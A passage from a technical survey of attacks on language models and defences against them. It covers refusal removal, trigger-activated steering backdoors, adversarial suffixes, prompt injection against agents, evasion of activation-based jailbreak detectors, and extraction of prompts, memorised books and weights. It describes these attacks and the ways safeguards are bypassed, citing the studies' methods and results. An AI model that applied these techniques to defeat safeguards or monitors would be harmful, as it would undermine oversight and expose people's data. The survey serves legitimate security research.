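Removing the refusals from a private copy of an open-weight model doesn't affect anyone else's service. It could harm people outside the conversation, such as the targets of malware or the subjects of abusive images. This is a major concern for a developer deciding whether to publish weights, but much less of one for an organisation that serves an unmodified copy, unless one of its teams picks an abliterated version because it refuses less often.

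Developers can make the removal harder. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, start from the fact that an attacker has to calculate the refusal direction before removing it. Their defence rewrites a few neurons that contribute little to the model, much as the Lazarus backdoor does, so that harmful requests produce a large extra signal at right angles to the refusal direction. The attacker's subtraction then mostly finds the decoy. If the decoy is ten times as large as the real difference, for example, the cosine similarity between the calculated direction and the real one is only:

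1 / √(1² + 10²) ≈ 0.10

Without the defence, removing the calculated direction made Llama-3-8B-Instruct comply with 85.1% of harmful requests on average. The defence reduced this to 1.8%, and kept the average below 10% in all six model families tested. One optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single GPU, compared with one to fifteen hours for the defences that require retraining.

A persistent attacker does much better. Muhamed and colleagues tested an attacker who removes a direction, recalculates it on the altered model and removes the new one, for up to eight rounds. The attack's success rate rose as high as 65%, compared with 58% against the best retrained defence in the same test. They also tried Heretic, a free tool that automatically searches for the best edit to the weights and takes no expertise to use. Its best result in 200 trials fell from 88.7% to 18%.

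These tests assume that the attacker won't fine-tune the model and doesn't have a copy from before the defence was added. The second assumption is false for every model already on the web, because a developer can't recall the downloads. For a new release, the defence would stop people who run a standard script once, but fine-tuning is cheap, so the defence probably wouldn't delay a determined attacker for long.

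### Changing activations on a running server

In *Activation Surgery*, Jenny, Dentan and colleagues (2026) changed a model's activations during individual answers. For each forbidden request, the attacker writes a harmless version that differs by as few words as possible. In their example, a question about making a bomb becomes one about making a book. The attacker then compares the model's activations for the two requests at the last token of the prompt. Wherever they differ by more than a chosen amount, the attacker replaces the forbidden request's activations with the harmless version's, or with a mixture of the two. The attacker has to do this one layer at a time, because each replacement changes what the next layer computes. If the attacker replaces too many activations, the model answers the harmless question instead, and if too few, it still refuses.

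On Llama-4-Scout, the method produced usable answers to 32.8% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 7.1% without it. This result isn't comparable with the 85.1% for removing a direction from Llama-3. Many studies count any answer that isn't a refusal, while Jenny and colleagues read the best candidates and counted only answers that someone could act on. However, they also made success easier by trying 32 settings for each request and needing only one to work. The success rate also depends on the attacker's effort. For requests about cyberattacks, allowing up to three twins instead of one raised it from 39.8% to 69.1%.

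An operator who checks only the prompt and the stored weights will find nothing wrong, because the attack changes neither. Jenny and colleagues recommend verifying the running software and the activations as well. But an outsider has to break into the server first, and would then have to write a twin for every request, which is an awkward way to corrupt other people's answers. Projection would suit such an intruder better, because one direction, calculated in advance on a private copy of the model, works on every user's requests.

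### Steering stored in the weights

Ordinary steering needs software that adjusts the activations during each answer. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) builds the adjustment into the weights so that it happens only when a trigger is present. The attacker needs write access to the checkpoint before deployment, but not control over the server.

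The method edits a matrix W that turns the activity of a layer's neurons, k, into an addition to the activations. It looks for a change Δ to that matrix with two properties:

Δk ≈ αz when the trigger is present

Δk ≈ 0 on ordinary prompts

Here z is the compliance direction, which is the refusal direction reversed, and α sets the strength. Both conditions can hold because ordinary prompts don't use every possible pattern of neuron activity. If the third neuron were always inactive on ordinary text and active on the trigger, changing only the third column of W would affect the output only when the trigger appears. Real neurons rarely respond only to the trigger, so the method uses combinations of neurons that ordinary prompts barely activate.

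The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered on StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether an answer is useful to the person asking.

| Model | Original model | Edited, no trigger | Edited, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.3% | 1.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 2.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.9% | 6.3% | 45.7% |

The edited models kept at least 97% of their average performance on ordinary benchmarks. When Yin and colleagues dropped the second condition on the Llama-3 model, it answered 63.7% of harmful requests even without the trigger and kept only 61% of its performance, so any routine test would have exposed the edit.

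Earlier edits of this kind taught a model to begin its reply with a word like "Sure" when the prompt contained the trigger, but the model often refused a sentence later. Changing the activations makes the compliance last longer. Input filters helped but did not fully stop the attack. The best of three defences reduced the Llama-3 model's compliance rate with the trigger from 53.5% to 10.6%.

Lazarus makes a model write one fixed command, whereas this edit stops a model from refusing any request that contains the trigger. An attacker would benefit most from the edit in a model with access to a company's data or tools. But Yin and colleagues measured only answers to harmful questions, and nobody knows how well the effect would carry over to actions.

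### Searching for text with the same effect

A customer of a closed model can't set its activations directly but can influence them through the input text. Adding a string of apparent nonsense, called an adversarial suffix, to the end of a forbidden request can make a model comply. According to Derya and Sunar, Arditi and colleagues found that these suffixes work by suppressing the same refusal direction that projection removes.

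The standard way to find a suffix is a method called greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. The attacker picks an agreeable opening for the reply, y, and looks for the suffix x that makes it most likely after the request q, which means minimising:

loss = −log p(y | q followed by x)

At each step, the method shortlists replacement tokens using the model's gradients, which estimate how the loss would respond to a change at each position. It tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats, often for hundreds of steps. Calculating gradients requires white-box access, so an attacker who wants to break a closed model has to search on an open one and hope the suffix also works on the closed one.

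Suffixes found on open models worked well against some older closed models. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), a suffix found on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo and on Gemini 1.5 and 2 Flash. *SALSA* (2026) describes a generator trained on suffixes from three open model families and tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Against GPT-4o, an existing method's success varied sharply depending on which open models supplied its suffixes. All of these closed models are well over a year old.

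*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) provides the most useful evidence for people running agents. The researchers hid instructions in the emails, files and web pages of a simulated workplace, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the unauthorised action. GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time against Qwen3-4B, the open model used to optimise its injections. Injections optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

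Hofer and colleagues also tested a black-box method called TAP, in which a second language model rewrites the injection after seeing how the agent responded. It succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B and about 5% on GPT-5. Access to the weights therefore gave no advantage in these tests, even against the open model, because GCG's search was unstable with a reasonable amount of compute. An attacker with an account on a closed service would do better to experiment on the service itself.

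Transfer could be more effective than these results suggest if attackers used larger open models or better search methods. The source models in the GPT-5 test were small, and *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which moved fluent jailbreak prompts between open models, found that larger models were better stand-ins for other targets. Search methods are also improving. *Claudini* (2026) reports that algorithms designed by Anthropic's Claude beat existing ones on five open models, including two that Claude had not used during development.

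A more thorough search may not produce a more portable suffix, though. *AnchorRep* (2026) compared 15 suffixes from five open models and found that the less optimised ones succeeded 71.3% of the time on new requests, compared with 46.3% for the others. A long search probably fits the suffix too closely to the request it started from. The comparison tested transfer between requests, not between models, but overfitting could also hinder transfer to another model.

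Fine-tuning a public model incidentally gives it some protection. According to *Snare* (2026), suffixes found on a base model largely stop working after LoRA fine-tuning. However, an attacker who can query the fine-tuned model can still search for new ones.

### Agents that exchange activations

Agents in a group normally send each other text, which an operator can log and filter. Some newer designs skip the text and pass the key-value cache, the stored intermediate results described earlier, directly from one agent to the next. This saves time and preserves information that would be lost in writing, but it also lets an attacker who controls the connection between two agents change what the receiving agent computes without sending any text.

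In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on internal states in a chain of four agents that plan, criticise, refine and judge an answer, all running Qwen3-4B. They first attacked the agents with malicious text and recorded how the internal states changed. They then added the typical change to the states of a run without malicious text. Altering the handoff from the planner to the critic this way cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 87.0% to 43.4%. Random changes of the same size at the same place left accuracy at 87.9% on average, so the direction of the change mattered.

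The 43.4% is the strongest result from a search over layers and strengths. The median accuracy across all valid settings for this type of handoff attack was 81.0%, so an attacker who couldn't test settings beforehand would usually do little damage. But the directions also worked on new problems, where handoff attacks kept 92% of their effect, so an attacker could test settings on a private copy first. Directions trained to cause wrong answers did far more damage, lowering accuracy to 2.7% in one case.

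The team also built a detector that learns the normal size of the activations at each layer from clean runs. It raised false alarms on about 4% of clean runs and caught 85% of the weakest changes to handoffs, 94% of those twice as strong, and all of those four or eight times as strong. It did much worse when the attacker altered an agent's own states instead of a handoff. When the attacker used the specially trained directions, it caught only about 5% of these changes at any strength, even though they cut accuracy to between 20% and 29%.

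The attack requires internal access, for example through a compromised server or a third-party component that stores or forwards caches. The experiments measured only wrong answers, not data theft or tool misuse. Few organisations need to worry about this attack yet. An organisation that adopts such a design should ask who operates the software between the agents, because a log of the agents' messages will no longer show everything that passes between them.

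### Detectors that read activations

If harmful requests leave a recognisable mark on the activations, an operator could look for that mark and block the request. A detector called JBShield looks for two signals, one for harmful content and one for an attempt to evade the safeguards, and raises an alarm only when both are present. The JBShield paper reports that in some settings no attack got past the detector, including attacks designed to evade it.

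Derya and Sunar evaded JBShield's detector by exploiting its requirement for both signals. They changed the GCG search to suppress refusal and the harmful-content signal together, ignoring the other signal. On Llama-3-8B, the search produced suffixes for 88 of 100 harmful requests. Of those suffixes, 53.4% evaded the detector and drew a harmful answer, which is about 47 of the original 100 requests. When JBShield also steered the model back towards safety, the rate was still 30.7%.

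They then designed a replacement, RTV, which measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and five token positions. This gives a fingerprint f of 15 numbers. RTV compares the fingerprint with those of ordinary harmless requests and ordinary harmful ones, using the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here μ is the average fingerprint of a group, and Σ describes how the 15 numbers vary, individually and together. With only one number, d would be its distance from the average in standard deviations. A request far from both groups is suspicious, because text that suppresses refusal tends to produce a mixture of readings that neither kind of ordinary request produces.

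RTV caught all 164 prompts designed to beat JBShield. When Derya and Sunar attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it worked, their best method succeeded on 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many search steps. That is a large improvement, but JBShield's developers had also attacked their own detector and found it secure. The test of RTV covered one model, and an independent researcher may find a better attack.

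RTV also has trouble with attacks that require much less access. It caught only 58% of prompts from PAIR, a black-box method in which a language model rewrites the request in fluent English until the target complies, while JBShield caught 77%. This weakness may be hard to fix because fluent prompts produce activations much like those of harmless requests. At its threshold, RTV also wrongly flags about 5% of ordinary requests, or about 50,000 a day for a service that handles a million.

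Another defence trains the model on its activations instead of adding a filter. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained five reasoning models so that a disguised harmful request would produce the same activations as the plain version just before the answer begins. They then trained a separate attacker against each model. The attackers broke the undefended models almost every time, but their success rate fell to nearly zero on three of the five models after the training. The method worked less well against prompt injection, where the attacker still succeeded 37% of the time on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and the defence largely failed on Google's Gemma-4-E4B.

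Shah and colleagues also found that a single direction accounted for much of what the models had learned about jailbreaks. Subtracting it from a trained model made the model comply with jailbreaks again. The training can therefore protect a service whose users only send text, but not a checkpoint that anyone can download and steer.

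## Recovering prompts and training data from a model

A model can leak private text from its current prompt or its training data. The risk depends on what private text these contain and on whether the model's interface returns only words, their probabilities, or the activations.

### What probabilities reveal about a hidden prompt

Every token in the context can affect the probability of every possible next token, so a hidden instruction changes the probabilities of words the model never writes. Suppose an operator tells a travel assistant not to mention a rival airline. The answer may start with "Hello" either way, but the instruction might lower the chance of starting with the airline's name from one in a million to one in ten million. Someone who can read the probabilities would see that change even though the answer doesn't show it.

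In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a second model, an inverter, to recover prompts from a target model's next-token probabilities. Its training data paired about 2 million instructions with the probabilities the target model produced for each. An earlier method used only the probabilities for the first token of an answer. Nazir and colleagues used up to 64 tokens, because some words in a prompt affect the answer only later. In one example, the inverter could recover the word "afraid" only after several tokens, when the target model wrote "fear".

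Collecting every probability at every step would be expensive. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, but about 4,600 probabilities per step hold the same information as the full set, because the model computes all its logits from the same few thousand numbers.

The table shows how often the inverter recovered a hidden prompt word for word.

| Target model | Hidden prompts | Best earlier inverter | Nazir and colleagues |
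|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Similar to the training prompts | 23.4% | 51.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Requests for code | 16.9% | 60.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat | General requests | 6.6% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Requests for code | Not tested | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | General requests | Not tested | 5.1% |

The often-quoted rise in prompt recovery from 17% to 60% is the best case, and the 17% comes from a method that used only text. Llama 3 was harder to invert, probably because of its more thorough post-training. The inverter used on Llama 3 was slightly weaker, but the same version still recovered 56.7% of code requests to Llama 2 Chat.

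System prompts were even harder to recover. The inverter's guesses scored about 8 and 11 on two collections, using BLEU, which measures the overlap between two texts from 0 to 100. Further training on 50 examples raised the second score only to 16.

That weakness matters because customers of a commercial service normally see probabilities only for their own requests, where the only text they can't already read is the operator's system prompt. The 60% figure would apply to someone who could see the probabilities for other people's requests.

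Users of production models typically have no access to token probabilities, as Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Extracting books from production language models*. Some interfaces return only the probability of the most likely token but let callers make chosen tokens more or less likely, and a caller can use that setting to work out the other probabilities. Sixteen steps would require 16 × 4,600 = 73,600 probabilities, each needing several queries, which an operator should notice. Some providers have blocked the attack by removing the setting.

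An inverter also works best on the model it was trained for. When Nazir and colleagues used one trained for Llama 2 on Mistral 7B, it did worse than a text-only method. An attacker therefore needs either a copy of the target model or many queries to train a new inverter.

### Working from the answers alone

Ye and colleagues tried to recover prompts using only the text of a model's answers. They trained an encoder to convert the answers into a cleaned-up internal representation, then had the same model decode it into a prompt. This raised BLEU scores by an average of 4.77 points over methods that use a separate inverter.

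In the same tests, the best earlier methods recovered only about 4% of user prompts exactly. One of them, a text-only inverter, had recovered 21% of prompts from Llama 2 Chat in the tests by Nazir and colleagues. Ye and colleagues targeted the same model, but they used far less training data and sampled the answers at a high temperature, which makes them more random. An exact-recovery rate is therefore a poor predictor of how many prompts an attacker could recover from a deployment whose prompts and settings differ from those in the test.

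Exact recovery may be the wrong measure of a leak, because a guess that gets most of a medical question wrong still reveals private information if it includes the patient's name. An attacker who wants a system prompt may find it easier to prompt the model to repeat it, which is an application-layer attack.

### Activations are nearly as good as the text

Activations reveal far more. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, no two prompts produce the same final-layer activations in models of this type, so the activations identify the prompt uniquely. Finding it might still seem hopeless. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the number of possible ten-token prompts is:

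50,257¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷

But the activations at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it. Someone with the model's weights can find the first token, then the second, and so on, which takes at most:

10 × 50,257 ≈ 500,000 trials

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tests a method that needs fewer trials. At each position, the method adjusts an artificial token until the activations it produces are close to the stolen ones, then checks the nearest real tokens. With up to 2,000 candidates per position, it recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many search steps, it recovered 97.5% of a smaller set of 200. Most of the tokens it missed were common function words, so even an incomplete recovery would usually contain the names and other informative words.

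The more accurate version took 27.5 seconds per token, or under five minutes per prompt. An earlier method called SIPIT was faster and better, recovering all 100 prompts in a comparison at 0.65 seconds per token. An attacker who doesn't know the original prompt can still check the recovered text by running it through the model and comparing the activations.

These tests used a small model from 2019, very short prompts and exact activations. A larger model would require more computation for each trial, and rounding or added noise could make the right token harder to identify. The basic weakness would remain, because an attacker can still work out the prompt one token at a time.

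Customers of a commercial interface don't see activations, but in a split inference service, different machines run different layers and each passes its activations to the next. Such services mostly run open-weight models, so whoever operates one of the later machines probably also has the weights. A company that uses a split inference service should assume that those operators can read its prompts.

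If a stolen log file contains the prompts, the thief can read them. Inversion matters when the operator has left the prompts out to protect privacy but kept probabilities or activations. Słowikowski and Majewski give the related example of search systems that store activations computed from sensitive documents.

| What the attacker has | Commercial interface | Split inference service | Log file | Exact recovery in tests |
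|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Yes | Yes, on the last machine | If recorded | About 1% to 21% of user prompts to Llama 2 Chat, with earlier methods |
| Probabilities | Sometimes, for the caller's own requests | Yes, on the last machine | If recorded | About 5% to 60% of user prompts, depending on the model and topic |
| Activations | No | Yes, on every machine after the first | If recorded | 97.5% to 100% of ten-token prompts to GPT-2 |

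### Memorised text and how to recognise it

Text from the training data is a different problem, because it stays in the weights after the original files are gone. A model has memorised a passage if training has made it assign that exact passage an unusually high probability. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, calculate this by multiplying the probabilities of the passage's tokens:

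P(y | prompt) = Π P(yₜ | prompt and the tokens before yₜ)

If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 99%, it will write the whole passage about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 50% per token, the chance is less than one in a thousand trillion.

Extraction means getting a model to write out a memorised passage. In the standard test, researchers give the model 50 tokens from a training document and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50.

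A membership test checks only whether a text the tester already has was in the training data. The result alone can be damaging. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of HIV patients, confirming that someone's record was in the dataset would reveal their diagnosis.

Membership tests usually look for text that the model predicts unusually well. But some text is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it, and *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) notes that researchers dispute how reliable these tests are on large language models.

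Cooper and colleagues propose comparing the suspected text with similar text that the model cannot have seen, such as encyclopedia articles written after its training ended. If k of N comparison passages score at least as high as the suspected one, then:

p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

With none of 999 comparison passages scoring as high, p is 0.001, which means an unseen passage would score this high about once in a thousand tests.

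Comparing results with those for passages the model has never seen matters most when the passages are short. OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training data. Its success rate on unseen passages was about a quarter of that, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions would have happened without memorisation.

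A test can show that a model has memorised a passage even when an attacker couldn't feasibly extract it. For some books, the team could identify memorised passages that Llama 3.1 70B would write with a probability of only about 10⁻²⁷. Nobody could query the model enough times to see one of these passages appear, but someone with the weights and a copy of the passage could confirm that the model had learned it. A failed extraction also doesn't show that a text was absent from the training data, since another prompt might extract it.

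### From fragments of ChatGPT's training data to whole books

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues showed that a chatbot's safety training did not reliably keep its training data private. Simple, repetitive prompts made ChatGPT stop responding as usual and output text it had memorised. The longest exact passage was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to Ahmed and colleagues. OpenAI had not published the training data, so Nasr and colleagues counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a large collection of text the company had probably used.

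Two years later, Ahmed and colleagues recovered almost entire books. In August and September 2025 they tested four production models on thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States. They gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so without a jailbreak, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after one. The team also adjusted its requests to get past filters that block copyrighted text. The team counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These were the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

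| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The figures in the table can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from one run with settings chosen for that model. The table also shows an unusually successful case, since most runs recovered 10% of a book or less. As a check, the team tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and none of them could continue its opening.

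Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer in Anthropic's chat app, but companies routinely retire old models, so its removal may have been unrelated to the report. On 9 December, when the agreed 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems. All four models are now well behind the frontier, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current services.

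No provider filters the output of an open-weight model, and anyone who runs one can control exactly how it picks each token. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues studied 200 books and found that the amount memorised varied enormously by model and by book. In extreme cases, they could generate a whole book almost word for word, as they did for the first Harry Potter novel with Llama 3.1 70B.

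The problem extends to code. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI withdrew a popular programming benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified, after finding that frontier models reproduced its solutions almost exactly.

### How much fine-tuning brings back

Fine-tuning can make a chat model reproduce memorised text that it normally withholds. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from other books and reported recovering up to 85–90% of a book. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels brought out text by more than 30 unrelated authors.

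That headline number depends on a very generous way of counting. Liu and colleagues generated 100 versions of each passage and counted every run of five or more words that matched the book anywhere. Cooper (2026) objects in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that researchers normally require a match of 50 tokens, about 37 words. The detailed summaries also supplied names, events and their order, so a good writer could reproduce some short phrases without having seen the book. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o experiments alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 for each of the 81 books. These experiments produced scattered fragments that nobody could put in order without the original.

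A revised version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* gives enough detail to check part of this objection. In the tests on unrelated authors, the models covered 48.5% of a book on average, but only 5.6% of the covered words were in runs of more than 50 words:

0.485 × 0.056 ≈ 0.027

Runs that long therefore covered about 3% of a book on average. With the usual cut-off of about 37 words, the figure would be between 3% and 6%, because runs of 20 to 49 words made up another 6.1% of the covered words. The revision also compares each book with text generated for unrelated books to measure how much matches by chance, and finds about 11%. But this doesn't settle the point about summaries, because those generations came from summaries of different books. Running the whole procedure on a novel published after training, as Cooper suggests, would be a better test.

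Even so, some of the results are hard to explain without memorisation. Long matching passages in GPT-4o's output covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, and the longest single match in the study exceeded 460 words. Liu and colleagues argue that such results contradict OpenAI's 2023 assurance to the US Copyright Office that its models keep no copies of their training text. Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text and disputes only how much these experiments recovered.

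Safety training hides memorised text without deleting it, which matters more to an assessor than the amount recovered. Liu and colleagues found this in Llama 3.1 405B, whose developer released versions from before and after it was trained to follow instructions. By their generous measure, coverage was 92% in the early version and 10–25% in the finished one. Fine-tuning the finished version on Murakami's work raised coverage to 50–80%. A provider that lets customers fine-tune a model can't rely on the model's original refusals to keep its training data private.

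### Why classical model inversion rarely applies

The original form of model inversion targets a classifier, such as a face-recognition system with one category for each employee. The attacker looks for the input x that the model most confidently assigns to category c:

x* = argmaxₓ P(c | x)

The attacker starts with random noise and changes the pixels little by little to raise the model's score for one category. The result is a typical image for that category, and since each category contains only one person, it may look like that person.

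A language model scores possible next tokens and has no category for each person, and the input that makes a word most likely is often a string of nonsense. Searching for that input is also harder than searching for an image, because an attacker can't change words in small steps the way they can adjust a pixel's brightness. Even a successful search for typical text would reveal little, because averaging several customers' phone numbers doesn't produce anyone's real number, whereas an average of several photographs of one person still resembles them.

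Classical model inversion is more relevant when a company has turned a language model into a classifier with narrow categories, such as one that identifies the author of a message. For ordinary text generation, an assessor should worry instead about the model reproducing memorised passages word for word.

### What makes a leak more likely

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) lists duplicated text among the known causes of memorisation. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in books, probably because people quote and copy popular books widely. Models tended to reproduce more of a book if more readers had rated it online, with a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly.

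How easily famous books can be recovered is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a single private email. An email that appears once in trillions of training tokens is much less likely to be recovered, unless somebody has forwarded, archived and posted it in several places.

Models can also leak training text without an attacker. Barmina and colleagues found that ordinary sentences drew out much less training text than the openings of training documents did. But when they gave a model no prompt, or a single common word, it reproduced about as much training text as it did under attack in three of four tests. Most of this was harmless text repeated many times in the training data, such as licences, code and templates. In a model trained on a company's files, however, the repeated text might include a standard contract or an internal email footer.

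Fine-tuning on a small private dataset often means training repeatedly on data that an attacker can't get elsewhere. If a customer's address appears in five support tickets and developers make three passes through the dataset, the model trains on the address 15 times. An attacker may also already know part of a record. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) describes attempts to use known responses to recover private prompts from fine-tuned models that learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a text.

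An attacker who knows part of a training record can fill in the rest more easily with access to the model's probabilities. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model on internal notes, and a former employee remembers a sentence about a door code but not its four digits. If the interface returns only text, the former employee can only generate completions and guess which of them, if any, contains the right code. If it also gives the probability of each continuation, they can rank all 10,000 possible codes and try the most likely first.

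## Recovering a model's weights through its interface

The probabilities a language model returns carry information about its weights. Someone who recovered all of a closed model's weights would have a copy to study with full white-box access. So far, researchers have used queries to recover one layer of a few commercial models, and nobody has published a way to recover the rest.

### Why logits give away the last layer

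A model's last step multiplies the final activations h by a matrix W to produce the logits:

z = Wh

The number of entries in h, called the model's hidden width, is much smaller than the vocabulary. Llama 7B, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. It computes 32,000 logits from 4,096 numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently.

A small example shows how this reveals the width. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). An attacker sends three prompts and sees only the last column of this table.

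| Prompt | Final activations (hidden) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (5, 0) | (5, 0, 5, 10) |

Prompt C's logits are exactly twice B's minus A's, so C adds no new information. The same is true of any further prompt, since every pair of numbers is some combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row can be built from the others. Here the rank stays at two however many prompts the attacker adds, so the width must be two.

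Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this with real models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For Pythia 1.4B, the rank rose with each new prompt until it reached 2,048, the model's true width, and then stopped rising. Because rounding errors keep later rows from cancelling exactly, the team looked for a sudden drop in the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. For five of six open models, the estimate was within one of the true width. The exception was the smallest GPT-2 model, for which the estimate was 757 instead of 768. The team found that this model uses only 757 dimensions.

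The attacker can also use the same matrix of logits to recover the last layer's weight matrix, W, up to a change of coordinates. The result is WG, where G is an unknown square matrix. More queries can't remove this uncertainty completely, because rotating all the model's internal coordinates and adjusting every layer to match would produce a model with identical outputs.

For Llama 7B, the last layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million. That is roughly 2% of the model.

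### What it cost on commercial models

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned a full list of logits, but OpenAI's interface came close. It reported the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let callers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of tokens they chose. Adding a large bias B to token i pushes it into the top five, where the attacker can compare it with a reference token R:

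zᵢ − z_R = log pᵢ − log p_R − B

Each query gives four of these differences, so repeating the query across the vocabulary gives all the logits relative to R. The team tried this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
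| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The last-layer costs marked as estimates are for models whose weights the team chose not to extract. OpenAI also asked the team not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models, but Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had independently found the same weakness. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, using less than $1,000 of queries.

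A single stolen layer is of little use, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of having it. The width gives a competitor a clue to the model's size. Someone with the last layer could also learn something about how the provider's fine-tuning service works by checking whether the layer changes after fine-tuning.

The team notified the affected companies in December 2023. According to a post that accompanied the paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google and then OpenAI responded by limiting requests that combine logit bias with probabilities. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't stop it. An attacker who can set the bias but can't see probabilities can still raise a token's bias until the model picks it, and the bias needed shows how far the token's logit was below the top one. The best version takes 3.7 queries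 per logit. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable to the attack.

### What still leaks

Most commercial providers have since restricted their interfaces further. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes interfaces that no longer accept a logit bias and report a probability only for the token the model picked. Its attack, NightVision, works within those limits by sending prompts made of unusual text, such as emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols. A model that was not trained on anything similar spreads its probability over a large part of the vocabulary. The attacker samples each prompt many times, until the same set of tokens has appeared under every prompt, along with their probabilities. These probabilities form a matrix whose rank again indicates the model's width.

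On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average and exactly right in four cases. The time a model takes to begin its answer also gave a rough idea of its depth and total size, within about 53% for models with more than 3 billion weights. But the attack needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of weights. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost more than $200,000 and reveal only an approximate width, not the weights themselves. A competitor might pay that, but it seems a poor use of money.

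Returning only the order of the tokens, without their probabilities, protects the weights only partly. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) shows that enough full rankings reveal the model's width and a rough version of its last layer. The leak depends on how much of the ranking the interface returns. For Pythia 70M, an interface that returned between the top 370 and the top 16,000 tokens would let outsiders recognise the model without exposing its last layer.

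Logit bias can leak more than researchers realised in 2024. In exact arithmetic, an attacker can learn only the differences between logits, but Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recover the actual values from rounding errors. In the 32-bit floating-point format, neighbouring numbers just above 32 are twice as far apart as those just below it. A well-chosen bias can therefore make the model pick one token if the logits are 30 and 28, and the other if they are 29.875 and 27.875, although both pairs give the same probabilities.

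Recovering two logits exactly takes at most 52 queries if the attacker knows roughly what range they fall in and the server always picks the highest-scoring token. Chen and Gong used only the chosen tokens to extract the whole last layer of a small model, a matrix of 512 × 64 = 32,768 weights. As with the earlier attack, the recovered weights were correct up to a change of coordinates.

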